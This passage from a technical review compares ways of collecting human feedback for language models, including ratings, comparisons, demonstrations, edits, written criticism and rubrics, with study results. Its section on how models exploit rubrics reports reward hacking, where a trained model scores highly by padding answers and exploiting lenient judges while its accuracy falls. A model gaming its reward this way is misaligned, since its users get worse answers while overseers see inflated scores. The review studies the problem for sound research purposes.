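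It would be easy to conclude that annotators contradict themselves most of the time. But most of the mismatches involve a tie:

| Result | Share of the 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Both forms favoured the same answer | 27.3% |
| The forms favoured opposite answers | 14.2% |
| Tie in both forms | 13.3% |
| Tie in one form only | 45.0% |

When ratings and comparisons both produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time (14.2 out of 41.5). If the two forms were unrelated, the expected figure would be half. Across all 500 pairs, the labels matched 40.6% of the time, compared with 33% expected for unrelated labels with the same totals. The link between the two forms was therefore weak, even though outright reversals were fairly rare.

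People also disagree when they all give the same kind of feedback. Bansal and colleagues compared one worker's comparisons with the pooled verdict of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point whenever only one side said "equal". Under the same scoring, agreement between ratings and comparisons rises from 40.6% to 63.1%, which is almost the same. Much of the reported 60% disagreement between ratings and comparisons therefore looks like the ordinary disagreement between any two sets of annotators. Probably not all of it is, since two pooled labels should agree more often than a single worker and a pool do.

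Rounding may have added to the ties. The researchers rounded average ratings to whole numbers for their agreement check. If they did so here too, averages of 4.7 and 5.3 would have tied at 5.

The team also collected written explanations for 50 of the prompts. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that named two people once each. One of the two answers broke almost every rule, and the raters listed the violations and gave it a 2, while the other answer got a 4. Two of the three people comparing the answers still chose the one that broke the rules, one of them because the other was "kind of boring in comparison". Raters may judge an answer against the instruction, while people comparing answers judge it against the alternative. However, the study's abstract describes nearly the reverse, with raters rewarding dense answers and people comparing answers rewarding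 accuracy, so these examples are weak support for any general rule.

A further check suggests that the feedback format itself matters less than it seemed. When annotators rated both answers side by side, these ratings conflicted with the ratings of answers shown alone for 58% of pairs. Both sets of labels were ratings, so a difference in format can't explain the conflict. Either seeing the second answer changes people's judgement, or this much disagreement is normal for answers of such similar quality.

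Different people did the rating and the comparing, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the person. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same 33 graduate students do both. The students rated the answers in 720 pairs from Anthropic's 2022 data on a scale of 1 to 5, and compared the same pairs at a different time in a different order. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

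| Labels being compared | Same result | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| One student's ratings and comparisons | 60% | 12% |
| Two students' comparisons | 59% | 19% |
| Two students' ratings | 54% | 14% |

Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparisons give better data than ratings, although developers commonly assume they do. A student who switched between the two forms contradicted themselves less often than two students using the same form contradicted each other. But the form affected which pairs were difficult. Only about a quarter of the pairs that split the students badly in one form also did so in the other.

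The students never repeated a task in the same form, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user, measured this kind of inconsistency. When participants repeated 75 comparisons in which they had picked a side, they picked the same side 51 times (68%).

### Effects on the trained model

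Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. They had too few human labels for this, so they used labels from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new prompts, then measured the chosen answers' win rate against an older OpenAI model.

When people judged by comparing answers, plain Alpaca won 33.9% of the time. Using a reward model trained on ratings to select answers raised this by 5.3 points, and using one trained on comparisons raised it by 11.2. When people judged by rating answers, the ratings-trained model had the slightly larger gain, 5 points compared with 4.3. The researchers concluded that an evaluation favours whichever method was trained on the same form of feedback.

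With 553 prompts, chance can shift a win rate by about four points either way, so the human ratings don't reliably show which method is better. The pattern is clearer in a repeat with a different type of reward model and GPT-3.5 as the evaluator. The comparison-trained version led by 47.3% to 43.9% when GPT-3.5 compared answers, but trailed by 42.0% to 47.7% when GPT-3.5 rated them. The reversal persisted when the team converted the ratings into comparisons and trained both reward models with the same loss, so it seems to come from the judgements themselves. If a developer trains on comparisons and also evaluates with them, the win rate may be higher partly because the formats match.

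The 11.2 points are not proof that human comparisons train better models than human ratings, because the training used no human labels. The comparison data was also larger (46,500 labels against 24,600) and cost four times as much, partly because GPT-3.5 judged every pair in both orders.

Nvidia's study used human labels and made the two forms of feedback more comparable. Annotators first rated both answers to a prompt on helpfulness, from 0 to 4, and on four other qualities. They then said which answer was better and by how much, with no option for a tie. Usually three to five people judged each pair. Ratings and comparisons agreed far more closely than in the Alpaca experiment, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness. This is partly because the same people gave both judgements in one sitting, and partly because Wang and colleagues averaged the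 three most similar labels and removed pairs on which even those were far apart. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still leaned consistently towards one of them 45.5% of the time, a difference that a five-step scale is too coarse to show.

The team trained reward models from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the reward model has to score the better of two answers higher. These are the results, out of 100:

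| Training | On its own | After regression on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | n/a |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The best model trained on comparisons and the best trained on ratings did about equally well, and using both did best. Wang and colleagues took this to mean that the form of feedback matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels, including preference strength. Adding strength isn't always enough, though, since the margin alone did no better than the plain loss. The differences are also small, and the team used RewardBench scores to choose which saved version of each model to report, which could account for a few tenths of a point.

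In a more telling test, they converted the ratings into comparisons by subtraction. Training the regression model further on these comparisons gave a score of 92.9, no better than before, while training it on real comparisons raised the score to 93.7. The team also trained language models directly on each kind of data with DPO. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers to 805 prompts, the starting model had a win rate of 38.1%. Real comparisons raised it to 40.4%, and converted ratings lowered it to 32.6%. On a harder set of prompts, both versions fell below the starting model, but the one trained on real comparisons fell less. Subtracting existing ratings may therefore not give developers the comparisons they would have collected.

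### Ties

Annotators often can't tell which of two answers is better. The students declared no preference in 20% of their comparisons, and the pooled comparisons of Alpaca's answers came out equal 31% of the time. The plain Bradley-Terry loss has no term for ties, and developers usually drop these pairs. That loses information, because a tie suggests that the two scores should be close. One could instead count a tie as half a win for each answer, which gives the loss -½ ln σ(g) - ½ ln σ(-g). This loss is lowest when the scores are equal.

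Nvidia removed the option of a tie so that annotators would look harder for differences. In 22% of cases, the annotators' forced choices still averaged out to no preference, and the team left those pairs out of training. The guidelines also told annotators to choose the shorter answer if they saw no other difference. Some of the "slightly better" labels therefore reflect only length, and a reward model trained on them will learn a mild preference for shorter answers.

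### Strength of preference

The strength of a preference matters most when a change to the model improves some answers and worsens others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine one model that corrects a dangerous medical error and another that improves the style of two harmless answers. The second model wins two of the three comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only which answer won can always find the best model. Two developers might agree about every pair of answers but disagree about which prompts matter most. Their comparison data would be identical, so any such method would give them both the same model, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

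The Bradley-Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from how often people choose each answer. Whitfill and Slocum argue convincingly that this can't distinguish minor flaws from serious ones, because nearly everyone will reject the worse version whether it contains a spelling mistake or lethal advice. Most datasets also have only one comparison per pair, which isn't enough to measure how often people choose each answer.

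They propose asking annotators how much money an improvement is worth. Five annotators priced the difference between answers in more than 25,000 pairs, and the researchers trained the reward model to minimise the squared error between its score gap and the price. The annotators reported that this took about 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better answer. In one test, the researchers asked people to choose between two models that differed on only three prompts, then checked whether training on the labels for those prompts would have favoured the same model. Training on prices would have done so in 90% of cases, compared with 83% for plain choices.

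The gains were modest when the researchers trained a real 7-billion-parameter model. It favoured the better answer about as often as a model trained with ordinary DPO (51.6% against 51.1%), but did better when each pair counted in proportion to its price (56.7% against 52.8%). It did worse on pairs that differed mainly in style. On a hard benchmark, it won 5.9% of comparisons against 3.8% for the DPO model, which the researchers describe as almost 55% more wins. No money changed hands, and five people's prices are weak evidence of how a large workforce would use them.

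A cheaper option is to ask whether a preference is slight or clear, but such labels bring back the problem of Mara and Tom, since one person's "clear" may be another's "slight". *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by comparing strength only among labels from the same annotator. If Tom calls one preference clear and another slight, the reward model is trained to give the clear one a larger score gap.

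They tried this on a public dataset with four annotators per pair. Stated strength added 0.6 points on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, which was well within chance. Response time didn't help, perhaps because annotators were also filling in other fields. The share of the four annotators who agreed added 3.0 points. This is consistent with the spelling example, because agreement helps a reward model predict which answer people prefer, which is what the benchmark tests, but it is a poor measure of how much the difference matters.

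How strongly people say they prefer an answer may still help in deciding which labels to trust. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called an answer much better chose it again in 34 of 46 repeats, compared with 17 of 29 for those who had called it slightly better. The numbers are too small to rule out chance, but the researchers used only the stronger preferences to test their models. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) avoids strength scales by showing an AI judge two comparisons and asking which has the larger gap between the better and worse answer.

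### More than two answers at once

Ranking several answers at once, as the InstructGPT annotators did, yields more comparisons from the same reading than judging separate pairs. In best-worst scaling, a lighter task, annotators see four items and pick only the best and the worst. Those two choices give the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except the middle two. Judging the same four answers as two separate pairs would give only two comparisons.

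Kiritchenko and Mohammad found this method more reliable than a rating scale for judging how strongly a text expresses positive or negative feeling. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) applies it to language model output. Annotators saw 718 sets of four sentences of praise and picked the most and least intense in each. Because every sentence appeared in several sets, the researchers could score each one on a continuous scale. They used these scores to check the ratings of AI judges.

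These were short texts judged on one quality. Four long answers to a programming question are harder to keep in mind, and an annotator may start skimming. The five comparisons also aren't independent, since one misreading of the prompt can spoil them all. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method for comparing whole groups of behaviours, which raised the final performance of simulated robots by 69%. But people can't take in pages of text at a glance, as they can a group of moving robots.

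Annotators can also compare answers to different prompts, for example by judging whether an answer about eggs is better than an answer about painkillers. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, a 2024 study, such comparisons trained better reward models than comparisons within a prompt, especially when the answers to each prompt were very similar. They would also help to put answers to all prompts on one scale. However, the study used simulated labels, and people may find it strange to compare answers to unrelated questions.

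### When each form suits

Ratings suit decisions that need a fixed standard, such as choosing which answers are good enough to use as demonstrations. Wang and colleagues recommend regression models for this kind of filtering because a predicted score of 3 out of 4 still means "mostly helpful". Their best comparison-trained model gave scores from -33.5 to 2.7, and an answer that scored -15 was equally likely to be the better or worse answer in its pair. Ratings also suit cases where there is only one answer to judge. Each point on the scale needs a written description and, where possible, the same person needs to rate all the answers to a prompt.

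Comparisons suit best-of-n and reinforcement learning, where the reward model mostly has to rank similar answers to one prompt. They also help when most answers are good, because a comparison can still separate two answers that both deserve a 7 out of 7. About 80% of Alpaca's answers received more than 4 out of 7, and human raters gave many of them a 7. Today's models are far better than Alpaca, so even more of their answers will score near the top of a general quality scale.

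If annotators have to read both answers anyway, it makes sense to collect both comparisons and ratings, since reading is most of the work and Nvidia's results suggest that each adds something to the other. It is also worth asking how much better the preferred answer is, if the guidelines define each level concretely. Nvidia, for example, told annotators to choose "slightly better" only when the answers did not differ in correctness and "much better" when only one was correct.

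None of these experiments shows whether comparisons or ratings give the better model for the same money. Nvidia's annotators had already rated both answers on five qualities before they compared them, so their comparisons may have been more careful than ones collected alone. The 3-point gain from agreement needed four annotators for every pair, and a developer might do better to spend that money on four times as many pairs. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that the best method for choosing pairs depends on whether labels are scarce or plentiful. A fair test would spend the same number of paid hours on each form of feedback, use the best way of choosing what to show annotators for each, and judge the resulting models by both comparisons and ratings.

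## Collecting demonstrations, edits, written criticism and rubrics

When annotators compare or rate answers, they only judge existing ones, which helps little if the model never writes a good one. Annotators can give more information by writing an answer themselves, correcting the model's answer, explaining its faults or listing what a good answer needs. Most of these take longer than a comparison, so the model has to learn more from each one to justify the extra time.

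### Demonstrations

A demonstration can teach the model to write something it would never have produced on its own. However, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that supervised fine-tuning doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, and that the model learns to copy poor demonstrations along with good ones.

Their experiment at OpenAI used Reddit posts, each with a short summary by its poster. Some models learned only to imitate these summaries. Others went on to reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on about 65,000 comparisons. Annotators preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to the posters' own 61% of the time, against 43% for an imitation-only model ten times its size. Among models with 6.7 billion parameters, summary length explained about a third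 of the gap between the two kinds of training. Even after a correction for length, annotators preferred summaries from the comparison-trained model of that size to the posters' about 65% of the time.

The posters' summaries were not very good demonstrations, though. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) paid annotators to summarise posts from the same collection, and people preferred the new summaries to the posters' 72% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues had already spent thousands of hours of annotators' time on comparisons, and couldn't afford to collect as many careful demonstrations to test against them. Their comparison-trained models had also started by imitating the posters. Their experiment shows that comparisons can improve a model well beyond the demonstrations it began with, but not whether an hour spent comparing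 summaries improves it more than an hour spent writing good ones.

Annotators produce more labels per hour by comparing outputs than by writing demonstrations. Scheurer and colleagues' annotators took 62 seconds on average to choose between two summaries and 196 seconds to write one, so each demonstration took about as long as three comparisons. These summaries were at most 48 tokens long.

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Their method, DITTO, trains a model to write as one particular person would, using fewer than ten examples:

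1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the person's demonstrations.
2. Have it write several new answers to the same prompts, and assume that the person would prefer their own text to all of them.
3. Train the model on these comparisons with DPO.
4. Repeat with the updated model. Some of the comparisons now set the demonstrations against answers from earlier rounds, and others rank newer answers above older ones.

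With four demonstrations and ten new answers to each prompt, DITTO gets 40 comparisons per round without anyone having to judge them. Sixteen people tried the method by supplying four emails each, either written from scratch or edited from a GPT-4 draft. They then chose between different systems' emails for new tasks, without knowing which system had written which. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, compared with 55.5% for the same model with ordinary fine-tuning on the four emails and 51.6% for GPT-4 with the emails in its prompt.

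One of the researchers also compared 500 pairs of answers from the original model. A model trained on these comparisons did not come close to matching the one DITTO had produced from that researcher's four demonstrations. The comparisons helped more when the answers came from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, but 500 were still not enough to match DITTO. This result rests on one person's taste and a test of 20 pairs of answers.

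The results of the two experiments are consistent because the answers being compared differed in quality. OpenAI's model already wrote passable summaries, some clearly better than others, so choosing between them gave it useful information. None of the emails the researcher compared was close to what they wanted. Suppose a model writes an email in someone's personal style once in 10,000 attempts. Five hundred comparisons involve 1,000 emails, so the chance that even one has the right style is about 10%. The person can still choose emails that are slightly less wrong, but the model would need many such steps to reach their style.

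The aims also differed. Many annotators can more or less agree on what makes a good summary, and pooling their comparisons averages out their individual quirks. But someone who wants emails in their own voice wants the model to reproduce their quirks. DITTO's demonstrators also judged the results, whereas the Reddit posters had no part in judging OpenAI's models.

DITTO turns demonstrations into comparisons and does better than plain imitation of the same texts, so it isn't evidence against training on comparisons. In a separate test with 20 authors and GPT-4 as the judge, its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning averaged about 12 percentage points. However, the researchers noticed that models trained this narrowly, on a few emails, often refused to write computer programs, so they had to send such requests to the original model.

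### Edits

Correcting an answer can be much quicker than writing one. In the friendly but wrong answer about boiling an egg, an annotator could change only "ten minutes" to "six minutes". The edited answer is then a demonstration, and also the preferred answer in a comparison with the original. Because the two versions differ by one word, the reward model can't learn from this comparison to favor a particular tone or length, as it might from a comparison of two unrelated answers.

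To test their reward models, Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to improve summaries with as few changes as possible. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% of the time that a separate group of people preferred it. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. This bias towards longer summaries would have been harder to see in ordinary comparisons, where the better summary often differs from the worse one in several ways.

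An edit is most useful when the answer is nearly right. If the whole approach is wrong, the annotator has to start again, which takes as much work as writing a demonstration. An annotator who improves a draft may also keep its structure and style out of convenience, although DITTO's participants often changed nearly half of GPT-4's text.

### Written criticism

An annotator can also say what is wrong and leave the model to fix it. For the egg answer, the criticism might be "Ten minutes gives a hard yolk, so recommend six." Scheurer and colleagues turned such criticism into training data. A version of GPT-3 summarised a Reddit post, an annotator described the summary's most important fault, and the model wrote five revisions. The model then picked the revision that best dealt with the criticism, and the researchers used that revision for supervised fine-tuning.

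They collected 5,000 criticisms, 5,000 comparisons and 5,000 summaries written by annotators. People compared the resulting models' summaries with ones that annotators had written:

| Method | Preferred to annotators' summaries |
|---|---|
| Instruction-trained GPT-3, no further training | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuning on that model's first summaries | 27.3% |
| Fine-tuning on annotators' summaries | 28.9% |
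| Fine-tuning on revisions made after criticism | 31.3% |
| The same, plus best-of-64 with a reward model trained on comparisons | 50.8% |

Criticism did slightly better than demonstrations, but the small difference could be due to chance. Using best-of-64 with the comparison-trained reward model on the instruction-trained GPT-3 also beat every method that used only fine-tuning. Combining criticism with comparisons worked best, although the 50.8% comes from a separate evaluation.

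Writing a criticism took 183 seconds on average, almost as long as writing a summary. At the average speed for each task, 5,000 comparisons take about 85 hours, 5,000 criticisms 253 hours and 5,000 summaries 272 hours. Comparisons gave the better result in about a third of the time. The same annotator did all three tasks for a post, so the times probably depend partly on which task included reading it. Criticism should save more time on long answers, where an annotator can explain a mistake in a sentence instead of rewriting a page.

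Revising without any criticism accounted for much of the improvement. People preferred the model's revised summary to the original 59.4% of the time when it revised without criticism. Criticism raised this to 63.9%, and choosing the best of five revisions raised it to 69.1%. The chosen revision addressed the annotator's main point 57.4% of the time, but revisions written without the criticism also did so 30.8% of the time, by luck or because the fault was obvious. A project that reports better answers after human criticism should also test revisions made without it, or it may credit annotators with improvements the model could have made alone.

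Nvidia repeated the idea on a much larger scale and with ordinary chatbot requests. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 7,000 annotators to write two to ten sentences on how helpful each answer was. Three to five people criticised each answer, and other annotators edited some of the answers in response. The team left out answers that most critics found perfect or not helpful at all, since neither kind is worth editing. The final data included criticism of about 82,000 answers and edits to about 14,000.

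Separating the two jobs led to an unexpected problem. Early on, editors often ignored the criticism and changed what they personally disliked, usually making answers shorter. The team had these edits redone and kept both versions as a comparison, with the edit that followed the criticism marked as preferred.

The researchers used the data to train one model to criticise answers and another to edit them. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged. People's edits keep most of the original words, so a model can predict them well by copying the answer. Reinforcement learning stopped the copying, using a reward model that was trained to prefer the faithful edits to both the rejected edits and the unchanged answers.

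To test whether criticism helped, the team trained a second editing model without it. The table shows results before reinforcement learning. AI judges scored both tests, and Arena Hard has much harder prompts than AlpacaEval:

| Answers | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Edited without criticism | 67.4 | 84.5 |
| Edited with criticism | 64.4 | 86.4 |

The editing model did better without criticism on easy prompts, perhaps because it can spot the faults in a simple answer by itself. On hard prompts, only criticism helped. The Arena Hard scores each have a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the benefit there is likely but not certain.

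The advantage grew when the system wrote more drafts and criticised each one more thoroughly. It then scored 91.0 on Arena Hard, compared with 88.5 for best-of-16, which generates about as much text. In a small check, human judges rated the improved answer better for 16 prompts, worse for 7 and about the same for 21. If there were no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time.

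Running three models for every request is slow, so Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the original model on the system's finished answers. This raised the model's Arena Hard score from 85.0 to 88.4 without criticism or editing at the time of use. A weaker Llama model's score rose from 62.4 to 88.8, but it was also learning from a stronger model's drafts, so not all of its gain can be attributed to criticism.

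### Marking the faulty passages

A written criticism doesn't mark the words it refers to, so the model has to infer them. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had annotators highlight three kinds of fault in answers to factual questions: text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent; statements that were false or not supported by the supplied sources; and missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind.

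In ordinary RLHF, the language model receives one reward at the end of its answer. Wu and colleagues instead gave it rewards at several points in the answer. In their example, the question is whether water boils more quickly at high altitude. The model answers that it takes longer, which is false, and adds that water boils at a lower temperature there, which is true. Both sentences earn 0.3 for relevance. The false one loses 0.5 for accuracy, the true one gains 0.5, and the answer as a whole gains 0.3 for completeness.

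These rewards add up to 0.9, so the total is positive even though the answer is wrong. A true first sentence would have raised the total to 1.9, so training encourages the model to write one. The advantage of this method is that it penalizes the false sentence directly. If the whole answer received a single low score, training would need many answers to isolate the part people disliked.

Annotators rarely highlighted exactly the same words, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error. The reward models therefore scored whole sentences for accuracy and shorter segments for relevance. Marking the faults in one answer took about six minutes, as did comparing all six pairs from a set of four answers, so Wu and colleagues say the two methods take about the same time. However, the annotators making comparisons read four answers in that time instead of one. Wu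 and colleagues also cite an estimate that writing such an answer from scratch takes 15 minutes.

Annotators compared the new model's answers to 200 test questions with those of a model trained on comparisons. They found the new model's answer more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Its answers also contained fewer factual errors. The overall preference for the new model was weaker. Annotators rated its answer better on 61 questions (30.5%), worse on 49 (24.5%) and tied on the rest (45%), and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The evidence is stronger that marking reduces particular faults than that it makes answers better in general.

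Separate reward models let developers adjust the balance between qualities after collecting the feedback, which a single overall preference doesn't allow. Lowering the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers longer, more complete and more accurate, but also added irrelevant material. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, the average answer length rose from 102 to 179 as the model copied large parts of its sources. Someone still has to choose the weights, as with Coyne's separate qualities.

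### Writing and scoring a rubric

The forms of feedback described so far all require someone to read or write a particular answer. Experts can instead write a rubric before seeing any answers, and an AI judge can then apply it to as many answers as training requires. The best-known collection of rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test models on 5,000 medical conversations. Doctors wrote the criteria for each conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion has a positive or negative number of points and that the judge decides only whether the answer meets it. The points range from -10 to +10.

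In the same year, a paper called *Rubrics as Rewards* applied the idea to training. According to *MetaRubric* (2026), it extended reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks by using criteria specific to each prompt. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes two ways of turning the criteria into a reward. The judge can see the whole list and give the answer a single score, or decide on each criterion separately and leave the arithmetic to a formula:

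score = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total of the positive weights)

Criteria with negative weights describe faults, and the formula replaces any score below 0 with 0. Take the user who has already had ibuprofen and asks whether they can also take paracetamol. A pharmacist might write this rubric:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Says that most adults can take paracetamol as well | +8 |
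| Tells the user to stay within the dose on the packet | +5 |
| Warns that other medicines may also contain paracetamol | +4 |
| Names the main exceptions, such as liver disease | +3 |
| Recommends more than the maximum dose | -10 |

The positive weights add up to 20. Four possible answers would then score as follows:

| Answer | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all four positive criteria | 20/20 | 1.00 |
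| Says only that most adults can take both | 8/20 | 0.40 |
| Never answers the question but gives the other three pieces of advice | 12/20 | 0.60 |
| Meets all four positive criteria but recommends twice the maximum dose | (20 - 10)/20 | 0.50 |

The evasive answer scores higher than the short, direct one, and the dangerous answer still gets half marks. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out this problem, in which an answer makes up for a critical failure by meeting several easier criteria. One remedy is to group criteria so that an answer must meet all of them to earn any of the points. If the pharmacist combined the first two into one criterion worth 13 points, the evasive answer would fall to 0.35. But the short answer would then get nothing, because it doesn't mention the dose. For the dangerous answer, a heavier penalty is simpler. Deducting 20 points for the overdose would bring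 its score down to 0.

The weights therefore matter as much as the criteria, and it isn't always clear where they come from. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for not explaining why it weights some points above others. The criteria can also be wrong. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI, checked the 1,135 criteria in a related set, HealthBench Professional, against clinical guidelines, using an AI model for much of the checking. Of the 985 criteria about medicine, the guidelines supported 881, didn't mention 67 and contradicted 28. A criterion that contradicts the guidelines could do more harm in training than one they don't mention, because the model would earn points for going against them.

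Despite these faults, a good rubric can make AI judges more accurate. In *iRULER* (2026), a study of essay writing, an AI judge's scores agreed more closely with two experts' scores when it used a rubric (0.88 with the rubric and 0.76 without, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Rubric quality is crucial, and models don't yet seem to be good substitutes for experts in writing rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a test on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers in which AI judges were 27% more accurate on average with rubrics written by people than with rubrics written by models. In another test it cites, carelessly generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9%. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models asked to write medical rubrics captured some of the general intent of human-written ones but missed their detailed clinical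 criteria.

### How models exploit rubrics

A model is more likely to exploit a rubric's flaws in training than in testing, because it gradually learns which answers score well. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished two problems. The judge may give points for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important, even if the judge applies it correctly.

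Researchers trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, using one AI judge to award points and three stronger models to check its decisions. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the reward rose sharply while the score from the three stronger models levelled off. In the medical training, all three rejected 39% of newly gained points early on and 65% by the end. With a better training judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

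Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited things the answer only implied, or accepted a related statement instead of the required one. In the painkiller rubric, a weak judge might accept "follow medical advice" as a reminder about the dose on the packet. The most common mistake was giving full credit for a partly met criterion that contained "and", so splitting such criteria into separate items should prevent some of these errors.

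A better judge didn't solve the second problem. After medical training with the better judge, the three strong models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale of 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

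The rubrics suggest an explanation. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to checking that statements were true or that unwanted material was absent. Listing facts worth mentioning is easier than foreseeing every way an answer could mislead. If the pharmacist had forgotten the last criterion in the painkiller rubric, the answer recommending a double dose would have scored a perfect 1.00. Training on such a rubric rewards a model mainly for adding advice and does little to reward checking it.

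These results come from a 7-billion-parameter model, machine-written training rubrics and AI judges, and Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved what caused the decline. Having experts write the rubric may reduce the problem without removing it. In HealthBench, doctors gave 22.5% of the weight to correctness and to things an answer should avoid, but the researchers saw a similar pattern when they scored the trained model on it.

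*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training begins, while *MetaRubric* revises them during training in response to the model's mistakes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each step so that the model can't learn to satisfy one fixed list. This makes a rubric harder to game, but it doesn't add missing criteria. To find those, experts need to read high-scoring answers from the model in training and identify what they dislike that the rubric doesn't cover.

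### Costs and benefits compared

Most of the work on a rubric comes before training, when experts write it, and scoring answers afterwards is cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on about 320 prompts, with an average of seven expert-selected criteria each, and the AI judge cost about $12 for the whole run. Demonstrations, edits and written criticism need more human time for every new answer.

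| Form | Human time | What it adds | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 62 seconds for two short summaries | Which answer is better | Improved on imitating Reddit summaries |
| Demonstration | 196 seconds for a short summary, about 15 minutes for a longer answer | A complete answer, even of a kind the model never writes | Good for one person's style, but no fair test against comparisons for general quality |
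| Edit | Little if the answer is nearly right | Exactly which words to change | Mostly tested together with criticism |
| Written criticism | 183 seconds for a short summary | What is wrong and how to fix it | Small gains, mainly on hard prompts |
| Marked faults | About 6 minutes for a longer answer | Where each fault is and what kind it is | More complete and accurate answers, but an uncertain overall gain |
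| Rubric | Expert time for each prompt, then almost none for each answer | Requirements that apply to any number of answers | Can make AI judges more accurate, but training on one can make answers worse |

The times come from different tasks and shouldn't be compared too closely, but they suggest that comparisons are a sensible default when the model already writes some good answers, and that the slower forms are best kept for problems comparisons can't fix. A developer can check which applies by sampling twenty answers to each of several typical prompts. If some are good, annotators can pick them out. If all twenty share the same small fault, editing a few of them will demonstrate the correction. If none is close to what the user needs, someone has to write a better one.

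## Choosing the annotators and laying out the task

Who should write or judge an answer depends on what could be wrong with it. Any careful reader can see that an answer about boiling eggs is padded, but a pharmacist is much more likely to notice that an answer about paracetamol leaves out an important exception. Only the person who asked about the eggs knows whether they wanted one line or a full recipe, and only they will find out whether the eggs turned out as they wanted. An AI judge can partly assess all of these things and costs almost nothing to use.

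Developers get feedback from trained contractors, subject specialists, ordinary users and AI judges. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 95 papers and found it unclear how to collect feedback efficiently and without bias, especially on subjective questions. Later studies have answered parts of this question, mostly for one source of feedback at a time.

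### Contractors and specialists

Developers usually use contractors as annotators because they can direct their work. Contractors read the guidelines, ask questions, redo poor work and judge whichever prompts they are given. But they can lack the knowledge to judge well. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) cites earlier research in which crowd workers' judgements of summaries didn't correlate with experts', even though annotators can check a summary against the text beside it.

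Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a companion to its dataset of criticism and edits, used separate groups of annotators for general, scientific, programming and multilingual prompts. It contains more than 40,000 comparisons, and reward models trained on them scored about 10 points higher than earlier ones on two hard benchmarks. The earlier models differed in other ways too, so the gain doesn't show how much the specialist annotators contributed. A direct test would give the same programming prompts to programmers and to generalists.

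Specialists can also disagree about as often as people tossing coins. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten researchers in AI safety, with between six months and four years of experience, to score 135 research proposals from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had written the proposals. Four researchers scored each set of three alone, then split into two pairs, talked through their disagreements and revised their scores. The team then checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. These are the rates of agreement Baig and colleagues found for proposals answering the same question:

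| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

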